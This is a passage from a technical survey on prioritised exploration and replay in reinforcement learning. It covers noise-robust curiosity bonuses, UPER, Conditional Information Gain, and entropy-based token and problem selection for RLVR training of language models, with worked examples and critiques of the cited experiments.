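The action-based features came close to the best result without noise but had the worst result with it. LPM lost the least coverage when noise was added, but its lead over ensemble disagreement in the noisy version was well within the variation between runs (67.0 ± 14.6 against 61.0 ± 5.0). Without noise, it was clearly behind ensemble disagreement. In a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, LPM had the highest coverage both when a wall flickered and when an action triggered random photographs. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier states in the same episode did slightly better.

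LPM needs two networks, which takes about as much computation as noise subtraction and less than an ensemble. Its main weakness is inherent in rewarding learning progress. If a skill takes long practice before the error begins to fall, the agent gets no reward during that practice, just as it gets none for noise. The logarithm also makes the bonus depend on proportional improvement, so halving an error of 0.002 gives the same bonus as halving an error of 2. An agent could keep improving predictions that are already good enough.

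### Replaying by expected error

For replay, a simple way to remove noise is to average it out. Panahi and colleagues train a second estimator, h(s), to predict the average TD error in state s. After each observed error δ, they move the estimate towards it:

h(s) ← h(s) + step size × (δ − h(s))

The priority is the size of h(s). If the value estimate is correct and the reward is noisy, positive and negative errors cancel and h settles near zero. A consistent error of 1 does not cancel, so its priority stays high until the agent corrects it. When the agent is learning to choose actions, h depends on the action as well as the state. The learning algorithm EQRC already calculates h for another purpose, so using it to set priorities requires no extra computation to estimate it. However, h takes time to learn, and the priorities may be wrong until then.

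Panahi and colleagues tested it on their 50-state chain after adding noise to the reward at the end. The noise averaged zero but was lopsided, which especially harms naive prioritisation. Suppose the noise is +9 one time in ten and −1 otherwise. If the sampler draws transitions in proportion to their absolute errors, without importance weights, the value estimate settles 1.5 above the truth, because the sampler draws the rare high rewards too often.

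The noise harmed naive prioritisation, and expected-error priorities reduced the harm. The original prioritised replay algorithm handled the noise even better, although it ranks transitions by their noisy individual errors. Panahi and colleagues attribute this to its importance weights and occasional uniform draws.

### Replaying by information gain

Carrasco-Davis and colleagues instead set each transition's priority to an estimate of how much the agent can learn from it. Their method, Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay (UPER), uses the information-gain formula derived earlier for the parcel:

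p = ½ log(1 + E/A)

Here E is the epistemic uncertainty about an action's value and A is the aleatoric uncertainty. UPER estimates both by training an ensemble whose members each predict a distribution of future reward as a list of quantiles (the values below which given shares of outcomes should fall).

Suppose one member predicts quantiles of 2 and 6, and another predicts 4 and 8. Averaging the members gives quantiles of 3 and 7, whose variance is 4, so A = 4. The members differ by 2 on each quantile, which gives a variance of 1 between them. A training target of 8 is 3 away from the overall average of 5, which adds 3² = 9. E is therefore 1 + 9 = 10, and the priority is ½ log(1 + 10/4) = 0.63.

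Carrasco-Davis and colleagues include the distance to the target because ensemble members can agree and still be wrong. For example, members that started with identical parameters and trained on the same data would never disagree.

But this distance brings noise back into the priority, because the target includes the reward the agent happened to receive. Suppose again that the estimate is correct and the reward has a standard deviation of 2. The members agree and A is 4, but the squared distance to the target also averages 4, so the priority averages about 0.27 instead of falling to zero. Dividing by A still helps a lot, because the average would be the same if the standard deviation were 20. A learnable error of 1 on a transition whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 gets a priority of 2.3. TD-error priorities would rank the noisy transition first, at an average of 1.6 against 1.

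Dividing by A can also exaggerate negligible errors when the estimated noise is close to zero. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues suggest adding a small constant to the denominator.

#### The bandit and the gridworld

The first test of UPER used a multi-armed bandit, a set of options (arms) that each give a random reward. All five arms had an average reward of 2, but some were noisier than others, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 2.1. The buffer held one reward per arm. Each time the sampler picked an arm, the agent updated its estimate and the program replaced the stored reward with a new one.

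On average over ten runs, prioritising by TD error sampled the noisiest arm too often and the quietest too rarely, which left larger errors in the estimated averages. UPER did about as well as an oracle given the true error of each estimate. Prioritising the arms that the agent had sampled least gave results between those of TD error and UPER. The task favours UPER by design, since the arms differ only in their noise.

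Noisy options sometimes deserve more attention. Suppose an agent can draw 100 rewards in total from two bandit arms, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other with a standard deviation of 2, and estimates each arm's average from its own sample. If the agent starts with little knowledge and always chooses the arm with the larger information gain, it draws about 50 rewards from each, and the two expected squared errors add up to 0.080. Drawing 5 from the quiet arm and 95 from the noisy one reduces the total to 0.044. Extra attention to noise can therefore help when each sample is new, as in this bandit, but an ordinary replay buffer returns the same stored reward each time it replays a noisy transition.

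The gridworld was closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent passed through states with random rewards early in each attempt, and a much larger, fixed reward was at the end of the maze. It made five replay updates for every ten steps. UPER used visit counts to estimate epistemic uncertainty in this task. TD-error priorities concentrated replay on the noisy states, whereas UPER concentrated it on states near the end. UPER learned fastest, but TD-error priorities still beat uniform sampling, so replaying noisy states wasted some updates without cancelling the benefit of prioritising. The paper reports 300 runs in one place and 100 in another.

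#### Atari

The largest test covered 57 Atari games. The agent, a version of DQN, predicted quantiles of future reward and used ten output heads as its ensemble. The heads shared the lower layers of the network, but each stored transition trained a random subset of them, half on average, so that they would not all learn the same thing. Throughout training, UPER had a higher median score than the original prioritised DQN and the quantile agent with uniform replay.

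Ensembles and quantiles can themselves improve an agent, so Carrasco-Davis and colleagues also ran the ten-headed agent with other ways of sampling experience. Prioritising by information gain worked better than uniform sampling and better than prioritising by TD error or by epistemic uncertainty alone. The weaker result for epistemic uncertainty alone supports taking noise into account.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Each score averages only three runs per game. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues tuned UPER's learning rate, priority exponent and one other setting on five games, but kept the published settings for the baselines from earlier papers. Those five games included Asterix and Chopper Command, which they single out as examples of vastly better performance. The ten-headed agent with TD-error priorities is a closer comparison because it shared UPER's settings, but those settings had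 been chosen to suit UPER.

Training took about 162 hours per game, modestly more than the 149 for the quantile agent without an ensemble. A smaller test used another agent that predicts distributions, with two runs on each of five games where ordinary prioritising had helped little or done harm. UPER beat TD-error priorities on four of the games and matched them on the fifth.

#### Whether noise was the problem

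Panahi and colleagues included expected-error priorities, which are designed to filter out noise, in their control tests, but no prioritised method consistently beat uniform sampling. They concluded that noise does not explain why uniform sampling performs so well compared with prioritised replay. The one promising result came from a gridworld where falling off a cliff brings a large penalty. Individual runs with expected-error priorities had fewer sudden collapses in performance there.

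The two papers do not directly contradict each other. Panahi and colleagues' control problems contain little randomness, so there was little noise to remove. Better sampling may also do little for a small network on a small problem. Finally, Panahi and colleagues estimated an average error, which differs from the amount an agent can learn from a transition.

Still, the Atari result is weak evidence that noise had been limiting the performance of prioritised replay. Mavor-Parker and colleagues describe Atari games as "famously deterministic". If so, UPER's advantage there may come from something else, such as how it rescales priorities or how it responds to changing value estimates. Testing the same agents on the same games with measured amounts of added noise would help settle this.

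### Counting each piece of information once

Basing a curiosity reward on ensemble disagreement gives it some protection from noise, but rewarding each step separately can count the same information more than once. An agent that plans 15 steps ahead can collect the full bonus at every step for examining the same uncertain spot, even though the first look would resolve most of the uncertainty.

Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, address this with Conditional Information Gain, which reduces the bonus for anything that earlier steps of the same plan would already reveal. At each imagined step t, the program records how far each of the M ensemble members deviates from their average prediction, as a list of numbers uₖ(t). It then compares every pair of steps:

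K(j, t) = (1/M) Σₖ uₖ(j) · uₖ(t)

K(t, t) is the ordinary disagreement at step t. K(j, t) is large when the members disagree in the same way at both steps, which suggests that observing one would settle much of the other. The bonus is

b(t) = log[K(t, t) + n − overlap]

where n is the estimated noise, measured from the ensemble's remaining errors on its training data. For the second step of a plan, the overlap is K(1, 2)² / (K(1, 1) + n). Later steps use the matrix version of the same formula.

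Suppose the disagreement is 4 at both steps and n = 1. If the members disagree in unrelated ways at the two steps, the overlap is zero and the second bonus is log 5 = 1.61. If they disagree in exactly the same way, the overlap is 16/5 = 3.2 and the bonus falls to log 1.8 = 0.59.

Joseph and colleagues tested Conditional Information Gain on 12 tasks without task rewards, five of which included noise that the agent could trigger. They ran each method five times on each task. On three noisy gridworld tasks, agents using RND, action-based features and several other bonuses almost never succeeded. Only Conditional Information Gain and Plan2Explore, which rewards ordinary ensemble disagreement, kept succeeding, and Conditional Information Gain did better on all three. On one task without noise, it succeeded about ten times as often as Plan2Explore.

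It did not do best in every test. A method that rewards varied states had about twice as many successes in a maze with obstacles, but this advantage disappeared when Joseph and colleagues added noise. On an easy manipulation task, Plan2Explore and RND covered all the configurations sooner. On a noisy button puzzle, a bonus that multiplies ensemble disagreement by novelty within the episode did best, and Joseph and colleagues could not explain why.

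In a maze without added noise, removing the overlap term from the formula slowed learning, but removing the noise term as well made no clear difference. The resistance to noise seems to come mainly from the ensemble, and the faster exploration from not rewarding the same information twice. The extra calculation is negligible for 15-step plans, but it grows with the cube of the plan's length, so it could become impractical over hundreds of steps.

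### Ideal knowledge-seeking agents

All of these methods rely on imperfect estimates. Separate theoretical work avoids this problem by assuming an ideal agent with unlimited computation. The agent assigns a probability to each of many possible environments and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then chooses the plan that maximises the total of some quantity over a fixed number of future steps.

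*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) compares two such agents. The entropy-seeking agent maximises the total surprisal it expects, while the information-seeking agent maximises the information it expects to gain about which environment it is in. The decomposition from the two coins links these goals:

expected surprisal = expected information gain + expected noise

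In a deterministic environment, each hypothesis predicts exactly one outcome. The agent can be surprised only because it does not know which hypothesis is true, so the noise term is zero and surprisal measures information. Both agents eventually behave optimally in computable deterministic environments.

In a random environment, even an ideal agent can do badly if it seeks surprisal. Suppose an agent has 100 steps and considers eight mazes equally likely. Exploring takes 20 steps and identifies the right maze, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, and there is nothing else to learn. At the entrance is a fair coin, and each toss takes one step and yields 1 bit of surprisal. Exploring and then tossing the coin 80 times gives a total expected surprisal of 3 + 80 = 83 bits, while tossing it 100 times gives 100 bits. An agent that maximises surprisal therefore never enters the maze, although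 it models the coin perfectly and plans without error. An agent that maximises information gain explores the maze, because exploring yields 3 bits of information and tossing the coin yields none.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, shows this in a gridworld with a source of random observations next to the starting square. The entropy-seeking agent stopped exploring and watched the noise, while the information-seeking agent explored normally. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) likewise says that noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent from working out which environment it is in.

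Laurent Orseau, the computer scientist who developed the entropy-seeking agent, acknowledged the fault in an interview, saying that the agent "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever" (*Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Muehlhauser, 2013). *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduced the information-seeking agent as the solution. The paper proved that this agent does not treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the results even of actions it does not take.

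They also proved that the information-seeking agent avoids inescapable traps, where it would have nothing left to learn. An agent rewarded for accurate prediction might deliberately enter one, as in the dark room problem.

No computer could run this agent in full, because its main version considers every environment that a program could simulate. This also makes an unusually wide range of things learnable for it. If a short program generated the static on a television, the agent could in principle identify the program and then predict every frame. A neural network would almost certainly fail to do so, and the static would be noise to it.

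## Training language models on their most uncertain tokens

Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train language models to solve mathematics and programming problems. The model writes a solution, and a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. One complete attempt, called a rollout, may contain thousands of tokens. Each token is an action, but the model gets a single reward for all of them.

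A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several rollouts on the same problem and gives each one an advantage:

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight rollouts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct rollouts get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in a rollout, so it reinforces the commas in a correct solution as well as the step that solved the problem. Researchers have therefore asked whether some tokens should count for more than others.

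### Forking tokens

Token entropy, H, is the entropy of the model's predicted probability distribution over the next token. It depends on the preceding text, so the same word can have high entropy in one place and almost none in another.

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, answer problems from AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition. They measured the entropy of more than a million tokens in its answers. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth were above 0.672. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.693 nats, so the model was far more certain than that at most positions.

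The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "suppose" and "because", which often start a new line of reasoning. Those with the lowest were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forking tokens. They tested this interpretation by changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Raising the temperature at forking tokens gave much better scores than raising it elsewhere, which could turn the output into nonsense. Lowering it did more harm at forking tokens than elsewhere.

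### The 80/20 experiment

Wang and colleagues then trained three Qwen3 base models on about 17,000 mathematics problems with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. In one version every token contributed to the update, and in the other only the 20% with the highest entropy in each batch did. The table shows average accuracy over 16 attempts per question.

| Model | Tokens used | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six benchmarks |
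|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | All | 55.83% | 45.63% | 66.59% |
| 32B | Top 20% | 63.54% | 56.67% | 70.69% |
| 14B | All | 45.21% | 38.13% | 61.40% |
| 14B | Top 20% | 50.42% | 42.92% | 64.39% |
| 8B | All | 33.33% | 25.42% | 53.71% |
| 8B | Top 20% | 34.58% | 26.25% | 54.23% |

The 32-billion-parameter model gained 7.71 points on AIME 2024 and 11.04 on AIME 2025. The 14B model gained about five points on each, and the 8B model hardly changed. When Wang and colleagues trained the 8B model only on the other 80% of tokens, its performance dropped substantially.

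The tests that showed large gains have few problems. Each year's AIME has 30, so a gain of 11 points is about three more problems solved, and averaging over 16 attempts does not remove chance differences between training runs. On MATH-500, where the 32B model already scored 94%, the gain was half a point. The 32B model's answers to AIME 2025 also grew from about 9,000 tokens to 11,800, and the extra reasoning may account for some of the improvement. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on forks keeps the model exploring for longer, and that small models lack the capacity to benefit.

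The 8B model's ability to match full training with the high-entropy 20% of tokens does not show that those tokens are special, because a random 20% does almost as well. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on a random 20% of tokens and reached 42.60% accuracy, compared with 43.55% using all tokens. The drop after training on the low-entropy 80% is better evidence, since that set was four times as large and still did worse than the high-entropy 20%.

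Ordinary training may also concentrate on high-entropy tokens without any filter. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared a 14B model before and after RLVR on 2,048 tokens of mathematical text. The half of the tokens with the highest entropy accounted for 99.8% of the total change in log probability, and the top 5% accounted for half of the total. This is partly arithmetic, because a token that already has a probability of 0.999 can hardly become more likely.

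Other groups have had mixed results with the 80/20 rule:

| Model and method | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 12.15% | 11.64% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 18.53% | 17.86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 29.05% | 29.88% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 48.47% | 48.81% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 34.39% | 34.35% |

The first three rows come from *Which Tokens Matter?* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the next two from *GMTS* (Lv, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), and the last from Li and colleagues. The studies used different sets of mathematics benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row. In the last row the averages are equal, but the AIME score fell from 5.83% to 1.84% when training used only high-entropy tokens. None of these models has more than 8 billion parameters, so the results fit Wang and colleagues' finding that the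 benefit appears only in larger models, but do not confirm the gain at 32B.

### Rare tokens and the Relative Surprisal Index

Tokens sampled at high-entropy positions tend to have low probabilities and therefore large gradients. The gradient on a sampled token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) is A(1 − p), where A is the advantage and p is the token's probability. This is the pretraining gradient multiplied by the advantage. With the same advantage, a token with a probability of 0.01 gets a gradient 99 times as large as one with a probability of 0.99.

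All tokens share the same network parameters, so a large update from a low-probability token can shift the probabilities of more likely tokens in the wrong direction. Tokens with a positive advantage should become more likely, but when Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined one training step in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, slightly less than half of those with a probability above 0.75 did. One remedy they propose adjusts each token's advantage according to its probability, and the other isolates low-probability tokens within each batch.

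This advice seems to conflict with the 80/20 rule, but entropy and probability measure different things. Entropy describes the choice the model faced, and probability describes the option it happened to take. Lv, Zheng and colleagues combine them in the Relative Surprisal Index:

RSI = 1 + log p / H

The index compares a token's surprisal, −log p, with the expected surprisal at that position, H. It is zero when the token is exactly as surprising as expected, positive when it is more predictable, and negative when it is more surprising.

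When the entropy H is 1, a token with p = 0.5 has an index of 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, and one with p = 0.01 has an index of 1 − 4.61 = −3.61. Lv, Zheng and colleagues trained their 7B model only on tokens with an index between −6 and 0.8, so it would learn from both. At this entropy, the band drops only tokens with probabilities below about 0.0009 or above about 0.82. When the model is more certain, the same band covers higher probabilities. At H = 0.1, it keeps tokens with probabilities from about 0.50 to 0.98, so it would drop the token with p = 0.01.

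The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and tested them on three years of problems each from AIME and the easier AMC, with 32 attempts per problem.

| Model | All tokens | Yang and colleagues' method | RSI band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 12.15% | 11.83% | 14.25% |
| 3B | 18.53% | 18.32% | 21.83% |
| 7B | 29.05% | 28.87% | 31.24% |

Nearly all of the gain came from AMC; the gain on AIME was between 0.1 and 0.7 points. Both limits of the band seem to matter. Removing the upper limit cut the 3B model's average score to 19.14%, and removing the lower limit cut it to 18.45%. A fixed band of probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9 gave 16.16%, worse than using every token.

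The upper limit differs between models, however, and each reported limit was the best of three on the same benchmarks. With a limit of 0.9 instead of 0.8, the 7B model's gain falls from 2.19 points to 0.08. The experiments also used only one random seed, so the advantage over ordinary training is less certain than it appears in the table.

### Gradient size, attention and the sign of the reward

Entropy also ignores the advantage. In the group of eight rollouts above, a token in a correct solution has three times the advantage, in absolute terms, of a token in a wrong one. Lv, Zhang and Zhang therefore rank tokens by an estimate of gradient size, which they call GMTS:

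score = |H × ω|

Here ω is the factor by which the training method multiplies the token's gradient, and it is usually close to the advantage. A token with an entropy of 0.5 in a correct solution scores 0.87, while a token with an entropy of 1 in a wrong solution scores 0.58. Ranking by entropy alone would reverse their order.

Training on the top 20% of tokens by this score beat training on the top 20% by entropy in all four mathematics comparisons on Qwen2.5-Math models, by 1.3 to 3.4 points. The gains over training on every token were smaller. With DAPO, they were 0.5 points for the 1.5B model and 1.7 for the 7B model, and with GRPO they were 2.1 and 0.4. On programming tasks, the method beat training on every token by 0.3 to 1.0 points. On Qwen3-8B, the gain over training on every token was 2.4 points, but the baseline scores came from Wang and colleagues, who allowed outputs five times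 as long during training.

Li and colleagues instead measure the entropy of a language model's attention, the weights it assigns to earlier tokens as it produces a new one. Attention entropy is high when these weights are spread over many tokens and low when they fall on a few. It is almost unrelated to token entropy (correlation −0.19 across about 98,000 tokens), because a model can be unsure what comes next while relying on only two or three earlier facts.

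Training Qwen3-8B-Base on only the 20% of tokens with the highest attention entropy failed in five of eight runs. The other three scored 12.31% on AIME, against 5.83% for training on all tokens, but excluding the failed runs makes the method look better than it is. Training on the lowest 20% was stable but averaged 31.72% on four benchmarks, below the 34.39% from training on all tokens.

A gentler version kept every token, gave more weight to tokens with low attention entropy early in training, and then shifted weight towards those with high attention entropy. The average rose to between 37.15% and 37.40%, depending on the layer where attention entropy was measured. Reversing the order gave almost the same average, 36.85%, but lowered the AIME score from 9.75% to 3.78%. This is among the better-supported gains in this area, because Li and colleagues repeated the main comparison with three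 seeds and the difference was well outside the variation between runs.

*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect more from high-entropy tokens. The mutual information between the next token and the final reward cannot exceed the token's entropy, so a token with an entropy of 0.01 nats can carry, on average, at most 0.01 nats of information about whether the solution will succeed. High entropy makes a larger contribution possible but does not guarantee it, since a model may be uncertain between "thus" and "so" when the choice does not affect the answer.

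One experiment divided tokens into four groups, by whether the rollout was rewarded or penalised and whether the token's entropy was above or below average, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one group at a time. On AIME 2024, training on confident tokens in correct solutions took 5.5 times as many steps as training on uncertain ones to reach the same average accuracy. Training on confident tokens also trailed by 12% on pass@32, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 32 attempts. In wrong solutions, penalising the uncertain tokens worked about 1.5 times faster than penalising the confident ones.

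### Entropy collapse and entropy bonuses

RLVR often makes a model more certain overall. When a likely token leads to a reward, the update makes it even more likely. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for an entropy of 0.325. Raising the likely token's logit by 0.1 lowers the entropy to about 0.305, while raising the unlikely token's logit by the same amount increases it to about 0.345. Most sampled tokens are likely ones, so successful rollouts tend to lower entropy.

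If entropy falls very low (entropy collapse), the rollouts on a problem become nearly identical. They then tend to be all correct or all incorrect, which makes every advantage zero, so the model stops learning from the problem.

The traditional remedy in reinforcement learning is an entropy bonus, which adds a multiple of the entropy to the training objective, but this can raise entropy too far. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that entropy collapsed under plain GRPO but exploded when a term was added to maximise it, which made the policy unstable. Uncertainty may be useful when a model is choosing which method to try, but not when it is completing a word. Wang and colleagues point out that a uniform bonus also raises entropy where the model is rightly certain.

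They prefer a change called clip-higher. GRPO stops updating a token's probability once it has moved too far from its value when the model wrote the rollout. With a limit of 20%, a token at 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012, whereas a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Clip-higher raises the upper limit, typically to 28%, so unlikely tokens in successful rollouts can rise further. Cao and colleagues instead hold low-entropy tokens close to their original probabilities, most strongly those whose updates would reduce entropy fastest.

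### Rewarding certainty

Some training methods instead reward the model for being certain. A simple version sets each rollout's reward to the negative of its average token entropy. This requires no answer key, so developers could use it on problems whose answers nobody has checked.

Training a language model to give its most frequent answer more often can raise accuracy if that answer is usually right. Suppose a model faces ten maths problems, each with two possible answers. It answers seven of them correctly 60% of the time and the other three only 40% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 54%. If training makes it always give its most frequent answer, accuracy rises to 70%, although the model has learned no new mathematics. It also can no longer solve the other three problems, however many times it tries.

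From then on the reward cannot improve accuracy, but it still favours more predictable text. A model that repeats one sentence is almost certain of every token and earns close to the maximum reward without answering anything. Unless something stops training or penalises such text, accuracy can collapse after its early gain.

A milder form of this pattern appeared when He and colleagues reinforced only the confident tokens in correct solutions, even though a program checked the answers. Performance improved quickly at first, then levelled off as entropy collapsed. When allowed 256 attempts per problem, the model solved fewer problems than it had before training.

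### Why entropy alone cannot diagnose a run

A sharp rise in entropy can accompany training failure, although falling entropy is the more familiar warning sign. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, studied Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B across four model and dataset combinations. In each, the reward collapsed as entropy rose sharply. They then estimated how each token's update would change entropy and removed the updates that would raise it most, which kept all four runs stable. When they also removed updates that would lower entropy, every run collapsed earlier than with no filter. Gemma3-4B on MATH-500 lasted about 250 steps instead of 500.

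This is stronger evidence than a correlation because YSS and colleagues changed the entropy and observed the effects, but they chose settings prone to collapse. They also retested the 80/20 rule on the NuminaMath dataset, where it prevented Qwen3-4B's collapse but only delayed the rise in Gemma3-4B's entropy. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) describes failures in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. As the mismatch between the probabilities computed in training and in generation grew, entropy either collapsed or rose markedly.

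Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared six training methods on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B and found that entropy did not predict which would be most accurate. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet MATH-500 scores rose from 49% to 61% for the 3B model and from 36% to 71% for the 7B model. Another method, Clip-Cov, designed to slow the loss of entropy, gave the 3B model its best average score. But the 7B model's MATH-500 accuracy under Clip-Cov fell from above 60% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as its answers hit the length limit.

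Average entropy is ambiguous because it mixes successful and failed rollouts:

average entropy = share correct × entropy when correct + share wrong × entropy when wrong

Suppose half of a model's rollouts are correct, and entropy averages 0.2 on the correct rollouts and 0.6 on the wrong ones, so the overall average is 0.4. If accuracy rises to 90% and nothing else changes, the overall average falls to 0.24. It also falls to 0.24 if accuracy stays at 50% and both kinds of rollout lose 40% of their entropy. The entropy curves could look the same in both cases, even though the model has improved in the first and only become more repetitive in the second.

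Yu and colleagues found that wrong rollouts had higher entropy than correct ones on the same questions, clearly in 10 of 12 comparisons. They also sorted correct solutions by mathematical strategy. Every trained model they could assess had lost some variety, and GTPO lost the most, about 15%. GTPO's pass@64 fell from 92.8% to 85.6% for the 3B model and from 94.8% to 89.6% for the 7B model. Near-zero entropy left single-attempt accuracy largely intact but reduced the range of problems the model could solve with many attempts. The study used one seed per method, so the ranking of the six methods could easily change.

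Verma reaches the same conclusion from training runs on a small budget, writing that "entropy alone cannot classify a regime." In one run, entropy fell to a level that Verma had at first treated as wasteful, but accuracy on held-out problems was still rising. A rule that stopped training whenever entropy dropped too low would have ended this run, which turned out to be the best. Verma recommends reading entropy alongside held-out accuracy, pass@k, the spread of rewards within each group and answer length.

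## Choosing problems and past attempts for language-model training

Choosing which tokens to train on cannot help if every rollout on a problem earns the same reward. If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, each reward equals the group's average, so every GRPO advantage is zero. The group then doesn't change the model, although its rollouts took as much computation as any others.

Developers can reduce this waste by choosing which problems the model attempts, or by training again on rollouts it has already produced.

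### Why half-solved problems get priority

Suppose a share p of the rollouts on a problem is correct. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a correct rollout has an advantage of 1 − p and a wrong one has −p. The average squared advantage is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

In *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training*, Fatemi (2026) sets each problem's priority to the variance of its outcome, reasoning that larger advantages mean a stronger learning signal.

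| Correct out of 8 | p(1 − p) | Mean squared advantage after division | √(p(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1875 | 1 | 0.433 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.1875 | 1 | 0.433 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Standard GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, which gives every mixed group a mean squared advantage of exactly 1, as the third column shows. The measure is then no longer highest for an even split, which undermines the reasoning.

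The update itself still does. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that after division the update from one problem is

g = √(p(1 − p)) × (s₊ − s₋)

where s₊ is the average gradient of the log probability of the correct rollouts, and s₋ is the same average for the wrong ones. If one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65, but it makes up only an eighth of the group, so its side of the update has a total weight of 2.65/8 = 0.33. In an even split, half the rollouts have an advantage of 1, which gives 0.5. Without the division, the factor is p(1 − p) instead of its square root. Division therefore weakens the preference for even splits without removing it: the one-in-eight problem gets 66% of the even split's weight instead of 44%. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) derives the same curve and notes that it gives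 equal weight to problems solved 25% and 75% of the time.

The size of an update also depends on s₊ − s₋, which varies between problems and is partly random. If gradients vary about equally among correct and wrong rollouts, then after division the random part of the update has the same expected size in every mixed group, while the systematic part grows with √(p(1 − p)). The squared signal-to-noise ratio is then proportional to p(1 − p), with or without the division. This ratio justifies the rule better than the size of the advantages does.

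Problems the model solves about half the time are also more likely to produce a group with mixed rewards. If q is the model's true chance of solving a problem, all eight rollouts get the same reward with probability q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸. That is 0.8% when q is 0.5, 10% when it is 0.25 and 66% when it is 0.05. For Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of groups with identical rewards at 44%. DAPO discards these groups and samples more, so at that rate it would need about 1.8 times as many rollouts to fill a batch.

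Experiments give less support for a success rate of exactly one half. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ExGRPO*, trained three copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, each on problems from a different range of difficulty. The copy trained on problems with success rates between 25% and 75% improved most. However, they had removed the division by the standard deviation, so the result may not carry over to standard GRPO.

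Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Is Better*, argue that hard problems deserve more weight as long as the model sometimes solves them. They divide by the average absolute deviation instead, so the advantages in every mixed group have the same total size. They then give harder problems more weight. With the same model, this raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 37.61% to 39.79%. The case for avoiding problems that the model always solves or always fails is therefore much stronger than the case for any particular ranking of the rest.

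### Fatemi's problem queue

Fatemi tested the p(1 − p) rule by training Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 mathematics problems for 250 steps, without dividing by the standard deviation. At each step, the program takes the four highest-priority problems and generates eight rollouts on each. It then updates the model and recalculates those four priorities, using a running average of each problem's success rate. For 12.5% of batches, it instead picks problems from the queue at random.

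A queue ordered only by priority would stop selecting some problems. If the model fails a problem eight times, the problem's priority falls to zero and, like a stale priority in experience replay, stays there even if the model later becomes able to solve it. The priority of problems the model has mastered also falls to zero, so the program does not detect when later training damages the skills they need.

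Fatemi therefore moves unsolved and solved problems into separate pools. Every ten steps, the program retests three unsolved problems and one solved problem. An unsolved problem returns to the queue if any rollout succeeds, and a solved one returns if any rollout fails.

Retesting also catches problems that the model failed by bad luck. The model has a 43% chance of failing all eight rollouts on a problem it solves 10% of the time, so the unsolved pool will contain many solvable problems. But at three retests every ten steps, going through a pool of 200 problems once would take about 670 steps, far longer than the whole experiment.

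The model trained this way outscored one trained on randomly chosen problems at almost every checkpoint on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, with either one or four attempts per problem. Fatemi presents this as a proof of concept and did not repeat the runs with different random seeds. When Fatemi briefly extended training beyond 250 steps, performance fluctuated and seemed to level off. Prioritising makes the average advantage larger, so a learning rate tuned for random sampling may have been too high.

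Prioritised sampling left more than 600 of the 1,000 problems untried. Untried problems started with a priority of 0.2, while problems with three or five correct rollouts had a priority of 0.234, so untried problems were not selected while enough higher-priority problems were available. The prioritised model practised the remaining problems about two and a half times each on average, while random sampling covered the whole set once in the same number of steps. This repetition may explain part of the prioritised model's lead.

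Giving untried problems infinite priority would guarantee one attempt at each, but more than 60% of these problems were impossible or nearly impossible for Qwen2.5-7B, so the model would have learned nothing from most of that first pass. The solved pool stayed empty throughout, so the experiment never tested the protection against regression.

### Level replay in games

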